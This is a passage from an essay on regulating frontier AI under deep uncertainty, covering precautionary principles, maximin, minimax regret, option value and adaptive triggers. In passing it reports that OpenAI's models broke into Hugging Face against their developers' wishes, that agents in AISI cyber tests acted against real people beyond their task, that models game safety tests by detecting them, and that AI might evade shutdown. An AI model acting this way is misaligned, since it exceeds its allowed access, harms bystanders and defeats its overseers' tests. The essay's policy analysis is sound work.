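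In July 2026, shortly before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. He wants the Office to use its powers more actively. Officials can ask a company about a recent incident without an estimate of catastrophic risk, so disagreement among experts does little to justify learning of this one so late.

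## Precaution and the burden of proof

When nobody can estimate a risk well, whoever has to prove their case tends to lose. Officials at the EU's AI Office, for example, would struggle to contradict a developer that calls a catastrophe "unlikely", because they have no better estimate of their own. If the law instead made the developer prove that a catastrophe was unlikely, the developer would struggle for the same reason.

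Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are sure about it. If the principle applies to general AI, lawmakers could justify a rule without an agreed estimate of the risk. But it has many versions, and those that nearly everyone accepts justify much less than the disputed ones.

### Rio and Wingspread

At the UN's 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle. They declared that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

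In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They called for precautions against any activity that threatens people's health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships" remain unproven. They added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives both versions and describes dozens of attempts to turn them into something a regulator could use.

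Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, governments can't justify waiting merely because experts disagree. But a government that accepts this version can still reject an audit rule because it costs too much or wouldn't work. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, probably the principle's best-known critic, accepts weak versions as sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

The words "cost-effective" also partly bring back the need to estimate the risk. A regulator can compare two measures against the same danger without knowing how likely the danger is. If outside audits and incident reports cost the same and audits remove twice as much of the risk, audits are more cost-effective at any probability. But the regulator needs some idea of the size of the risk to decide how much to spend in total, and the Rio version gives no guidance on estimating it.

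### What a developer could prove

Under the Wingspread version, a company would have to show that its product is safe to some set standard, as drug makers already do in clinical trials before they can sell a medicine. Critics often assume that the company would have to prove safety with certainty, which nobody can do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception.

Frontier models have no obvious equivalent of a clinical trial. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the work of more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A legislature could require models to pass specified tests, but a model that passed might still be dangerous.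 If it instead required proof that a model would not cause a catastrophe, no developer could comply.

Still, a reversed burden of proof does not have to stop development. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies responded by adding safeguards and released the models anyway. But they chose the tests and safeguards themselves, which a law would presumably not let them do.

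The two sides can also share the burden of proof. People who want a rule would first have to offer some evidence that an activity could do serious or irreversible harm, and the company would then have to provide information to get approval. The EU AI Act presumes that models above the compute threshold carry systemic risk, and this presumption works a little like shared burden because the provider can contest it.

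The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's safety. A company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to study it, but if the product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise, the company may prefer not to study it. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice to companies against putting dangers in writing. In the example given, an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, and the email later helps the other side in court.

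### Choosing by the worst case

Someone who wants to choose without probabilities can use maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is better than 5. This is an odd choice if the numbers measure money, since it gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It makes much more sense if 5 means death and 6 means survival.

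Tokson argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, the best policy is the one with the best worst case (the maximin rule), and that for AI this means regulating now. He imagines government scientists telling the head of an agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, though they can't say precisely how likely this is. He thinks hardly anyone would want the agency to do nothing. Governments have already acted on risks they could only roughly estimate, in areas such as climate change, pandemics and genetic modification.

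Since maximin is far too cautious for ordinary decisions, its defenders limit when people may use it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed his limits from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has four conditions:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or what people know about them is very insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
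3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner (2004) argued that climate change meets the first three. Several possible outcomes are catastrophic, and people either don't know the probabilities or know that they are high. As for the gains, many economists put the cost of stabilizing emissions at about 2 percent of world production. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a loss of this size would delay the doubling of Americans' income per head from 2060 to 2062.

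Reliable probabilities are missing for general AI too, but this supports Tokson's case less than he seems to think, because he also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction step by step. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most experts put the risk at 10 percent or more. Field's figure for the AI Impacts survey is lower, with roughly 40 percent of respondents above 10 percent. If the experts' estimates are reliable, a regulator can use them to calculate expected loss and doesn't need maximin. Tokson could reply that regulation is justified either way, by expected loss if the estimates are reliable and by maximin if they aren't. That would be a reasonable position, close to Gardiner's on climate, but someone who trusts the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent could still resist it.

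Whether people care little about the gains depends on the rule. If a law holds each frontier model back for three months of testing, users get its benefits three months late, much like Schelling's two-year delay. A halt to frontier development could deprive people of far more. Bengio and colleagues describe general AI as already useful in health care, scientific research and education, and a patient whom a later model might help cure would not consider that a minor gain.

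Nearly everyone would call human extinction unacceptable, but maximin also requires that the outcome it guarantees be acceptable, which is doubtful for the strictest rules. To enforce a worldwide halt, governments might have to monitor every large data center, and perhaps much more. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues counted a total surveillance state as a catastrophe in its own right.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes invented disasters. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, finds that scholars who disagree about almost everything else accept this limit. A realistic outcome needs some scientific support, such as precedent, analogy or a mechanism that fits what people already know, but it need not be probable. An AI-assisted pandemic meets this standard fairly easily, since people have made biological weapons before and developers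 could not rule out that their models would help. Whether loss of control meets it is more debatable. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones. Their evidence predates December 2025, so it does not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That incident was far from a takeover, but it makes AI systems that act against their developers' wishes harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

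There is a bigger problem, which appears when we write out the options:

| Policy | If frontier AI is harmless | If frontier AI is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Full benefits | Catastrophe likely | Catastrophe |
| Outside audits | Nearly full benefits | Catastrophe less likely | Catastrophe |
| Worldwide halt that everyone obeys | Few benefits | No catastrophe | Few benefits |

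Maximin ranks policies only by their worst outcomes. Audits make a catastrophe less likely but don't rule one out, so strict maximin ranks audits and no rule equally. It supports only the halt, which fails the condition about gains. Moderate rules meet that condition but don't remove the worst case. Tokson describes California's SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for frontier developers, as a small step in the right direction. That assessment is reasonable for a bill that lowers a risk, but maximin doesn't support it.

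Gardiner's everyday example of maximin is buying insurance, which improves the worst case because the owner of a burned house gets paid. Most proposed AI rules, like smoke alarms, only make the worst case less likely. To defend them, Tokson needs a looser principle, such as the one the encyclopedia attributes to the philosopher David Resnik, that we should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Nearly everyone could accept this, though they would still argue about which measures are reasonable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle.

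*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. Some people lack precise probabilities and prefer to assume unfavorable ones. Others give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. If experts agreed tomorrow that the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 1 percent, people with only the first reason would go back to ordinary calculation, while people with the second would still want more protection than that calculation would justify.

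### When every option carries a risk

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein raises a more basic objection, that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing" and give no guidance. Every policy, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky policies forbids every option.

The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) states that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". By that test, nobody should release a frontier model, because nobody fully understands its potential effects. But nobody fully understands the effects of strict AI regulation either. It might delay medical research, or keep security teams from using the best models to find flaws before criminals do. A legislator who applied the test evenly could not justify either passing such a law or declining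 to pass it.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so a death that a new technology causes seems worse than a death it would have prevented. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Many films depict an AI takeover, but few people can picture a patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late. Interest groups also exploit the principle. Sunstein's example is European farmers who invoked precaution against their American competitors, who relied more on genetically modified crops. A large AI company could do much the same to smaller rivals.

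The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge of paralysis. He argues that regulators should first decide which harm they want to prevent, and may then use only a version of the principle that doesn't also condemn the precaution it recommends. Suppose a regulator sets the harm at a million deaths. Outside audits could hardly cause that many, so the regulator can require them without contradiction, but a long halt might. Around 60 million people die each year, and if AI would soon help prevent even 2 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to more than a million deaths. The 2 percent figure is hypothetical, but anyone who used the principle to support a halt would have to show that it was wrong.

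Sunstein himself later defended a narrower precautionary principle. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that special precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and people sometimes face uncertainty in Knight's sense.

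The expected-value argument for precaution requires a probability of catastrophe, so it is little help to a regulator who doesn't have one. The argument about delay fits climate change better than AI, since the people most worried about AI mostly don't expect the danger to be distant. The case for precaution with AI therefore rests mainly on Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein's principle avoids paralysis when only one of the options could lead to catastrophe. If strict rules moved development to countries with weaker safeguards, regulating could lead to catastrophe too, and the paralysis would return.

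### Decisions nobody can undo

The fact that a choice can't be reversed can be a reason for caution, even for people who simply weigh expected harms and benefits. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The land can't be restored once it is built on, so a developer who waits a year keeps both options. If waiting will bring better information, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Simple cost-benefit analysis leaves out this value and so favors the irreversible choice too often.

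Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is a close match in AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that nobody can monitor how they use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing one is worth 10 if it is harmless and −100 if it is dangerous, that the chance of danger is 5 percent, and that a year's delay reduces the 10 to 8.

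| Decision | Harmless (95%) | Dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait; tests catch every dangerous model | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Wait; tests catch half of them | 8 | −50 on average | 5.1 |
| Wait; learn nothing | 8 | −100 | 2.6 |

Releasing now looks worthwhile, since 4.5 is positive, but waiting is better if the tests catch more than 38 percent of dangerous models. Below that, the developer gives up a year of benefits for too little information. The growing unreliability of safety tests therefore weakens the case for waiting to test models, in addition to making the models harder to trust.

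The calculation still depends on the assumed 5 percent chance of danger. With perfect tests, waiting is better whenever that chance is above about 2 percent, so someone who puts it at 0.1 percent would release the model at once. If the possible harm is a hundred times larger, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent and that person would wait too. Option value therefore widens the range of people who can support a delay, but they still need to estimate the chance of danger.

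In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. For a frontier model, this might mean a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own servers and can still withdraw it. Sunstein also notes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time doesn't run backward. Some people use the word to mean that a loss is unique and nothing could replace it. Extinction would be irreversible in this sense too, and the objection to it doesn't depend on what anyone might learn by waiting.

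Opponents of regulation can also argue from irreversibility, because laws are hard to undo. Agencies defend their powers, companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay as well, and a start-up that closed because of a bad rule won't reopen when the legislature repeals it. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. If researchers will know much more in two years, a legislature that waits can write a better law.

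So the argument favors whichever delay keeps more choices open, which differs from case to case. A legislature can in principle repeal a registration requirement quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. The difference is smaller for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off, provided nobody has stolen a copy and no serious harm has happened yet. A licensing system that leaves only three companies in the market might be harder to reverse than the release of a model hosted this way.

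Waiting can also close off choices without anyone deciding to. Gardiner describes how the United States committed in 1992 to stabilizing its emissions and then kept building power plants. By the end of 2000, about four-fifths of the generating capacity expected for 2010 already existed, which made the target far more expensive to meet. AI companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and a government that waits several years will face an industry with much more to lose from any restriction.

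### When the worst cases dominate the average

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ignorance can make the expected loss larger, possibly without limit. His argument concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance, for an expected loss of $10 billion. If every tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, the larger losses add little:

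$$10 + 1 + 0.1 + \dots \approx 11.1 \text{ billion dollars}$$

If every tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, each step adds as much as the one before, and the total never settles:

$$10 + 10 + 10 + \dots = \infty$$

Losses in dollars are limited by the world's total wealth, but Weitzman's result concerned well-being. Economists often assume that each further cut in consumption hurts more as people get poorer. In one common version, well-being is $-1/C$, where $C$ is consumption, so every 90 percent fall in consumption makes well-being ten times worse, with no lower limit. If the probabilities of larger falls shrink too slowly to offset the growing harm, the expected loss is infinite and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

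Weitzman expected fat tails because people know so little. Someone who has only a few observations of a complex system has to allow that it may vary more than it has so far. Averaging over the possible levels of variability produces a fat tail, even if the distribution at each level has a thin one.

Disagreement among experts has a similar effect, without any infinities. Suppose a legislator gives 90 percent weight to the skeptics' estimate from the 2023 forecasting project (0.12 percent) and 10 percent weight to the concerned group's (20 percent). The legislator's own estimate should be

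$$0.9 \times 0.12\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 2.1\%$$

This is about 18 times the skeptics' figure, even though the legislator thinks the skeptics are very probably right, because almost all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong. In the earlier cost example, this legislator should support the $10 billion rule, which the skeptics would reject. People who treat disagreement as a reason to ignore the higher estimates are in effect giving those estimates zero weight, which takes more confidence than most skeptics claim to have.

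The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough, people are extremely averse to catastrophe, and society can't learn of the danger and respond in time. He also found the implications unbelievable. If the loss from extinction were unlimited, people should be willing to give up nearly everything to remove even a minuscule chance of it, such as from a giant asteroid, but they don't behave that way.

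That last point seems right, and it applies equally to AI. But Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring for AI than for climate. The planet warms over decades, so governments can observe the warming and tighten their policies. Developers replace frontier models every few months, and people who fear deceptive alignment think a dangerous system might give no clear warning. There is also far less evidence about the shape of the tail for AI than for climate, so nobody can say whether Weitzman's first condition holds.

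### The dispute over evidence

Bengio and colleagues say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Researchers have plenty of data on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for risks from future capabilities they rely on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. A legislature that demanded the same standard of evidence for every rule could act against scams but not against loss of control, even if loss of control were the greater danger, because scams are easier to study.

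Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes using evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that two US administrations with very different attitudes to regulation both told agencies to rely on it. The study examined citations in comments on possible federal AI rules and found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cite more research and legal sources than other commenters. But commenters can cite only what someone has published, and companies hold much of the relevant information.

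Rishi Bommasani and co-authors restated the case for evidence-based AI policy in 2025. They want lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. They accept that fields have different standards of evidence, with health officials relying on randomized trials and economic policymakers also using theory. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They think governments should respond to expert disagreement about AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control by producing more evidence. They recommend incentives for testing before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers.

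Casper and colleagues think calls for evidence can still do damage, because the existing evidence is biased. Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could learn little from it. Companies also fund or employ many of the academics who study AI. Bommasani's earlier article had 17 authors, and according to Casper and colleagues, five of them had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The 2025 version lists such ties.

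Recent statements about AI have been compared with older ones about tobacco, including a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress opposing any action without "reasonably positive evidence". The wording is very similar, but the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies and their allies were disputing evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe. The comparison works better for what AI companies know about their own models but don't publish.

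Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement that food companies print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since governments need such rules to get the evidence. The economist Alan Randall reached a similar view about precaution in general, arguing that regulators should require less evidence of a threat when the remedy will itself produce more evidence.

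Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. They consider the main drawback, some unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible" compared with the risks. This probably understates the burden, at least for outside assessments, which can be slow and expensive. But the largest developers had already promised to do much of what the measures require voluntarily.

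Bommasani's group and Casper's therefore want many of the same laws. Both would make developers disclose more, and neither first requires agreement on the probability of a catastrophe. They disagree mostly about rules that would stop or restrict a release. Bommasani and his earlier co-authors want strong evidence for such rules, while Casper and colleagues worry that it may come too late.

Process rules can't fully resolve disagreement about catastrophic risk, because a good record is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, nine successes give 95 percent confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 28 percent per flight. A government could receive flawless incident reports about frontier models for years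 and still have to decide whether to hold a model back without an agreed estimate of the risk. Bommasani and colleagues suggest settling part of that decision in advance by agreeing which evidence would trigger which response.

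## Choosing and revising rules under deep uncertainty

A legislature that agrees in advance which evidence would trigger which response still has to choose a rule to start with. Water agencies and flood planners face a similar problem, because their plans last for decades and their forecasts are often wrong. Some of their methods don't require agreement on probabilities, so they are a good test of premise 2, the claim that a workable rule needs an agreed estimate or ranking of risks.

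### Testing a plan against many futures

Analysts usually predict the future and then recommend the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, point out that this goes badly when nobody can predict well. People may choose a policy that works only if the forecast is right, or argue about the forecast and never get to the policy, as often happens with AI. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, starts with the policies instead:

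1. The people involved list their goals, the policies they might adopt, and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each policy hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. Everyone revises the policies to deal with those failures, weighs what the revisions would cost, and repeats the process until they settle on a policy.

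Nobody has to say which assumptions are right. The model only shows what would follow from each set of them.

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about rainfall, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. A case counted as a failure if the total cost was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases, which shared three conditions that did little damage individually: less rain, less of it seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

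RAND then tried the same early investments with a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown past a set size. Failures dropped from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which had 25 failures.

Lempert and colleagues report that even ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the new plan. They are describing their own method, and the failures happened only in a model, but the support makes sense because someone who expects no drought loses little by agreeing to check for one.

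RAND's other example is closer to AI because it concerns a rare disaster that people cause on purpose. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the federal government covers insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the program to cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 assumptions in thousands of combinations and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

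The official estimates had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing. At almost any other level of compensation, the program saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it. Much of what had seemed to be a dispute about the probability of terrorism depended on a political assumption about compensation that few people had examined.

Estimates of what an AI rule would cost may contain a similar assumption. They usually compare the rule with a future in which companies continue as before. If a government would respond to the first serious AI disaster with a sudden halt, the cost of that halt, weighted by the chance of a disaster, should be counted as a cost of having no rule.

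### Why nobody has done this for AI

Mengesha recommended robust decision making for frontier AI but did not run an analysis. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its author has not seen anyone use such computer modeling in AI governance.

The nearest equivalents use people instead of computers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants decide how to respond to a national crisis during the development of very powerful AI, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Girven writes that such simulations help show where experts' intuitions diverge. The exercises can expose a bad assumption, but a group of officials can work through only a few scenarios rather than thousands.

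In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible.

One obstacle is building the model. Hydrologists know fairly well how less rain affects an aquifer, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a licensing law would change the chance that people lose control of an AI system. Analysts could run several rival models. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) describes this as the purpose of exploratory modeling, in which the whole set of runs is informative even though no single run is a forecast. But people have to write these models, so a danger that nobody has thought of will be missing from all of them.

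Another obstacle is deciding what counts as a failure. The water agency could express failure in dollars. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making as a way to handle several objectives, so analysts could report deaths, lost income and lost freedom separately. This avoids hiding a value judgment inside a single score, but people still have to make that judgment when they choose a rule.

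*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) is more optimistic and recommends simulating AI rules before governments adopt them, mainly to find unintended consequences. Simulation seems realistic for narrow questions, such as whether companies would split a training run in two to stay under a compute threshold.

### Three policies and one table

A small version of the method needs only arithmetic. Suppose a legislature has three options and doesn't know whether the hazard from frontier AI is serious. The losses below are invented, and the units could be anything:

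| Policy | Loss if the hazard is serious | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 |
| Testing and reporting | 45 | 3 |
| Strict licensing | 10 | 40 |

The 45 is an average, since testing makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out.

One way to choose without probabilities is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a policy is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the situation. If the hazard is serious, licensing is best with a loss of 10, so having no rule has a regret of 100 − 10 = 90. The method picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

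| Policy | Regret if serious | Regret if not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Testing and reporting | 35 | 3 | **35** |
| Strict licensing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Minimax regret therefore favors testing and reporting. Maximin, which Tokson uses to argue for regulation, favors licensing, because its worst loss is 40, compared with 45 and 100 for the other two options.

A legislator who is willing to name a probability $p$ that the hazard is serious can calculate expected losses instead:

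$$\text{No rule: } 100p$$

$$\text{Testing and reporting: } 45p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 42p$$

$$\text{Strict licensing: } 10p + 40(1-p) = 40 - 30p$$

Having no rule is best when $p$ is below $3/58$, or about 5 percent. Testing and reporting is best from there to $37/72$, or about 51 percent, and licensing is best above that. Two legislators whose estimates differ almost tenfold, say 5.5 and 50 percent, should therefore vote for the same rule.

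The camps in the 2023 forecasting project were further apart than that. If we treat their forecasts as values of $p$, the concerned group's 20 percent supports testing and reporting, while the skeptics' 0.12 percent supports having no rule. As with outside audits, a low enough cost would lead both groups to agree, since even the skeptics should accept testing and reporting if it cost less than about 0.07 instead of 3.

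### How far the answer depends on the numbers

Since the losses are invented, it matters what happens when they change:

| Change | Minimax regret | Maximin | Testing has the lowest expected loss between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Testing | Licensing | 5% and 51% |
| Testing prevents less (45 becomes 70) | Licensing | Licensing | 9% and 38% |
| Licensing costs less (40 becomes 30) | Licensing | Licensing | 5% and 44% |
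| Licensing costs more (40 becomes 60) | Testing | Testing | 5% and 62% |
| A serious hazard is ten times worse under every policy | Licensing | Licensing | 0.5% and 10% |

Testing and reporting won only narrowly under minimax regret, 35 to 40, and three of the four changes reverse that result. The last row matters most for AI. Someone who thinks of a serious hazard as extinction would put the losses in that column far above 100, and would then choose licensing under minimax regret, however unlikely they thought extinction was. The method avoids the dispute about probability but makes the choice depend more on the dispute about severity.

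Another flaw of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody should choose can change which of the other policies wins. Suppose somebody proposes a worldwide halt, with a loss of 0 if the hazard is serious and 90 if it is not. The halt's largest regret is 90, so it doesn't win. But it is now the best policy against a serious hazard, which raises the largest regret of testing and reporting from 35 to 45. Licensing stays at 40, so it now wins. A lobbyist could exploit this flaw, so minimax regret is better for checking a decision than for making one.

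Robust decision making asks where a policy fails, which is more useful here. The next table varies two things at once, the probability that the hazard is serious and the share of the loss that testing prevents. It shows how much worse testing and reporting does, in expected loss, than the best of the three original policies:

| Chance that the hazard is serious | Testing prevents 55% | Prevents 30% | Prevents 5% |
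|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 11.5 | 24 |

If we count a shortfall of more than 5 as a failure, testing and reporting fails in 2 of the 12 cases, having no rule fails in 4, and licensing fails in 9. These counts are not probabilities, and adding more rows near 0.1 percent would make having no rule look better.

The conditions under which a rule fails are more informative than the number of times it fails. The testing and reporting rule fails badly only when the hazard is likely and the tests prevent little of the harm, much as the water plan failed only under a combination of conditions. A legislature that starts with this rule can therefore watch for both conditions and prepare to move to licensing if they seem to hold.

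Premise 2 is therefore false for inexpensive rules such as testing and reporting. It is closer to true for strict licensing, because supporters of licensing have to show that the hazard is likely or extremely severe.

### Rules that expect to change

An adaptive rule includes conditions for tightening, loosening or ending it as evidence arrives. The water agency's five-year check was an example. For AI, such a rule might combine reporting duties, "if-then" triggers, review dates, a sunset clause and emergency powers.

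Reporting duties provide the evidence for choosing and revising rules. A regulator that receives every developer's test results and incident reports can compare them over time, which no single company can do.

A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that if a model is found to be able to do X, its developer must do Y. People with very different forecasts can accept the same trigger without changing their minds about the risk. Suppose Y would cost a company $100 million. A skeptic who sees a 1 percent chance of X expects the trigger to cost only $1 million, while someone who considers X likely gets protection in the situation they fear. The two camps in the 2023 project would probably agree on some triggers, such as a finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

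A review date requires the government to reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force if the review is missed. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. This can force a debate, as in 2007, when Congress debated terrorism insurance because the law was about to expire. Supporters of an AI rule have reason to prefer a review date, especially if they expect a deadlocked legislature, while people who fear permanent bureaucracy will want a sunset clause.

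A power to revise a rule is weaker than either. The Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold, for example, but no particular event forces it to.

Emergency powers let regulators respond to dangers that the triggers miss. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, long before investigators had finished their work. They could do this without a new law or agreement on the probability of a third crash. But they had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, so having emergency powers doesn't guarantee that officials will use them early.

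Mengesha proposes a way to test such arrangements before a crisis. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it, and what resources they had set aside. A company might have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The idea suits a divided field because companies that can't agree on how likely a crisis is can still share their plans.

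The registry might also reveal gaps in existing company policies. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that escapes its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, which those policies have no explicit trigger for.

### One trigger, from measurement to duty

An inspector couldn't check the trigger in a rule such as "If a model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, its developer must add safeguards." A more precise law could require an outside evaluator to run a human uplift study with 200 novices, half of whom may use the model. The developer would have to add safeguards if access to the model raised the success rate by at least 15 percentage points.

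In the study, 40 of the 100 people with the model succeed, and 20 of the 100 without it. The increase is 20 points, but with groups this small, chance could account for some of it. The 95 percent confidence interval is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.12$$

or about 8 to 32 points. Whether the model has crossed the line depends on which number the law uses. The estimate of 20 is above 15, but the low end of the interval is not. If the law used the high end, a measured increase of only 4 points would be enough to trigger the duty.

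The dispute over which end of the interval a law should use is a dispute over the burden of proof. If the law uses the low end, the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, and if it uses the high end, the developer must prove that it is not. A study with 1,000 people in each group would settle the matter by giving an interval of about 16 to 24 points, but it would cost far more and might take longer than the model stays on the market.

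If the law uses the estimate, the trigger is met, and the developer must notify the regulator within five days, tighten security around the model's parameters, and limit detailed biology answers to verified researchers. The limit on answers ends when a second study, with new safeguards in place, finds an increase below 15 points. An inspector can check each step using dates, access records and the evaluator's report.

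The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recently went through a similar sequence. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

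The conditions were public and specific, and AISI acted within weeks. But AISI wrote them after the incident and decided for itself when it had met them. A legal trigger would set the conditions beforehand and give that decision to someone else.

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, few people in 1900 could have predicted that cars would lead to smog and suburbs, and by 1960 many cities had been built around the car. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

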